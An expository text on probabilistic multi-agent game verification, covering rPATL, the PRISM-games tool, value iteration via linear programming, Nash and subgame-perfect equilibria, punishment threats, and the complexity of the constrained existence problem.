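rPATL, a probabilistic extension of ATL, can express, for example, that a coalition can reach its goal with probability at least 0.99, or that it can keep the expected number of crashes below 1.5. PRISM-games, a program that checks such formulas, originally handled only turn-based games. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* extended the logic and the program to simultaneous moves. The engineer describes each agent as a module with its own variables and commands, and the program builds the transition table from them.

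To evaluate a formula about a coalition, the program merges the agents into two players. It then gives the coalition a common coin, whether or not the real agents have one. In the game above, it would assign A and B the value 1, although they can guarantee only ⅓ with separate coins.

For a goal with a deadline of k rounds, the program computes the exact value with k steps of value iteration. For a goal without a deadline, graph algorithms first find the states of value 0 and value 1, and value iteration then approximates the values of the other states. This can save a lot of time. In Purgatory, for example, the graph algorithms find the value of every state, so the program can skip value iteration.

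Each step of value iteration has to solve one matrix game per state. The closed formula covers only two moves per player, so the program uses linear programming. If zᵢⱼ are the entries of the matrix and xᵢ is the probability of row i, it maximises a number v subject to

- Σ over i of xᵢ · zᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j;
- xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and the xᵢ add up to 1.

The largest v is the value of the matrix, and the xᵢ are an optimal distribution. Suppose two players repeat rock-paper-scissors until one of them wins a round, and let x be the current estimate of player 1's chances after a draw:

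| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | x | 0 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | x | 0 |
| scissors | 0 | 1 | x |

The solution is to play each move with probability ⅓, which gives (1 + x)/3 against every column. Starting from 0, the iteration produces ⅓, 4/9, 13/27 and so on, and converges to ½.

By the logic's definition, "the coalition can reach the goal with probability at least q" is true only if a single strategy guarantees a probability of at least q. The algorithm instead checks whether the value is at least q. In hide-or-run, it therefore accepts the formula with q = 1, although no strategy guarantees reaching the goal with probability 1.

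### Two radios on one channel

The two-sided analysis assumes that everyone outside the coalition is hostile. An example in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* shows what this assumption can miss. Two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy to transmit once. In each time slot, a user transmits or waits. A transmission succeeds if the other user waits. If both transmit, their transmissions interfere and succeed only with some probability q < 1.

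If user 2 is hostile, user 1 is playing a version of hide-or-run in which user 2's single transmission is the snowball. The only difference is that a collision does not always make user 1 lose. If q = ½ and user 1 transmits with probability 0.01 in each slot until user 2 has used its energy, user 1 succeeds with probability at least 0.995 but may have to wait 100 slots on average.

In reality, user 2 probably just wants to send its own message. The two users can then take turns, so both succeed with probability 1 within two slots. Neither has a reason to deviate, because transmitting at the same time as the other would only lower its own chance of success.

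The outcome depends on the users' goals. If each wants to be among the first to transmit successfully, waiting for the other is no longer attractive, so both transmit in the first slot and each succeeds with probability q.

### Nash equilibria

When agents have separate goals, the game may have no single winner, and the usual question is which combinations of strategies are stable. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of one strategy for each agent such that no agent can increase its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

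A game can have several equilibria of very different quality. In this example, one hunter meets two others, who act as a coalition. Each cell gives the hunter's payoff and then the coalition's:

| | neither joins | one joins | both join |
|---|---|---|---|
| hunt alone | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| hunt together | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

The hunter hunting alone while neither of the others joins is an equilibrium, because either side would lose by changing its strategy alone. Full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and both sides prefer it. In a third equilibrium, the hunter cooperates with probability 4/9 and both others join with probability ⅓, but the payoffs are no higher than in the first. PRISM-games looks for an equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs, here 6 + 9 = 15.

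In a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with opposite goals, neither player can gain by deviating, so each player's strategy must guarantee the value. Hide-or-run has no Nash equilibrium from the hiding state, because no strategy of player 1 guarantees the value of 1. It does have an *ε-equilibrium* for every ε > 0, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. PRISM-games uses ε-equilibria for goals without a deadline.

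Its algorithm for equilibria resembles value iteration, but each state now has two matrices, one for the payoffs of each side. The program finds all equilibria of this one-round game and keeps the one with the largest sum. This takes much longer than linear programming. For randomly generated one-round games, the faster of the two solvers tested needed these times:

| Moves per player | Equilibria | Seconds |
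|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 27 | 46 |
| 16 | 81 | 2,370 |

The program may have to solve such a game in every state at every step. Some games take longer to solve than random ones. One with 12 moves per player had 523,251 equilibria and took almost two hours.

For goals without a deadline, the method also requires that play settle both sides' goals with probability 1, whatever the agents do. Otherwise the estimates can oscillate forever. The radio game fails this condition because both users could wait forever, but limiting the number of slots fixes this.

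### Winning sets as threats

In games with many rounds, agents can support an equilibrium by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. The two-player algorithms compute which threats work.

Suppose that transitions are deterministic, that every agent i wants to reach its own target Tᵢ, and that all agents see all moves. The agents agree on a single infinite play as their plan. An agent whose target lies on this play gains nothing by deviating. Any other agent i might try to divert the play to some state t. The remaining agents can then set aside their own goals and cooperate to keep i out of Tᵢ. From t on, i is player 1 in a reachability game and the others together are player 2.

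The plan gives i a payoff of 0, so the threat works only if t has value 0 for i. The plan is therefore an equilibrium if every state that a losing agent could divert the play to has value 0 for that agent. The states with value 0 for an agent are easy to find, because they are the first set that the almost-sure algorithm removes. In each of them, the other agents have a joint move that always keeps the play in the set, so they can carry out the threat without shared or separate coins.

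A spoiling strategy that leaves i a positive probability of winning is not enough to deter i from deviating. Suppose t is the throwing state of left-or-right, with i as the thrower. The others can prevent a sure win for i, but i can still win with probability 1 and so gains by deviating. In the one-round version they can hold i's probability of winning to ½, but i still gains because ½ is more than 0.

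This gives an algorithm for finding such equilibria. For each possible set of winners, it removes the losers' targets and every joint move from which a loser could divert the play to a state with positive value for that loser. It then searches the remaining graph for an infinite play that visits all the winners' targets. For any fixed number of agents, the running time is polynomial in the size of the table.

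Several things make threats harder to use. If the plan involves chance and gives i a probability p of success, the others have to hold i to at most p, so they need to know the value of t, not just whether it is 0. In the cold version of hide-or-run, where the value is about 0.586, a plan is safe if it gives i a probability of 0.6 but not if it gives 0.58. If the plan tells an agent to randomise, the others can't tell from a single move whether it did. And if the agents see only the states and not the moves, they may know that someone has deviated without knowing who, so they need a punishment that works against every suspect.

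A threat may also be implausible, because carrying it out could prevent the other agents from reaching their own targets. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those in which an agent has already deviated.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

We often want to know whether a game has an equilibrium with acceptable payoffs, for example one in which every agent reaches its target with probability at least 0.9. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a given payoff is NP-complete even for one-round games with two players. But if the two players have opposite goals, computing the value of a one-round game takes only polynomial time.

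*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies the *constrained existence problem*, which asks whether a game on a graph has an equilibrium in which each agent's payoff lies in a given interval. If the game involves chance and the agents maximise their expected payoffs, the problem is undecidable for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria, even when agents receive payoffs only at vertices where play ends. Turn-based games are a special case of concurrent games, so no algorithm can solve the problem for concurrent games in general. When two players have opposite goals, algorithms can answer the corresponding question about the value, though perhaps not quickly.

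The problem is often decidable in games without chance. Brice proves that it is NP-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria in games with parity goals and in mean-payoff games, where each agent's payoff is its long-run average reward.

The thesis also considers *strong secure equilibria*, for agents who do not trust each other. In such an equilibrium, no coalition can harm another agent without also harming one of its own members. For parity goals, the constrained existence problem for these equilibria is PSPACE-complete.

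Even games with chance become manageable if agents judge risk differently. An extremely pessimistic agent considers only the worst outcome possible under the chosen strategies, and an extremely optimistic agent considers only the best. As with sure winning, it matters only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are. The problem becomes NP-complete if every agent is either an extreme pessimist or an extreme optimist, and P-complete if all are extreme optimists.
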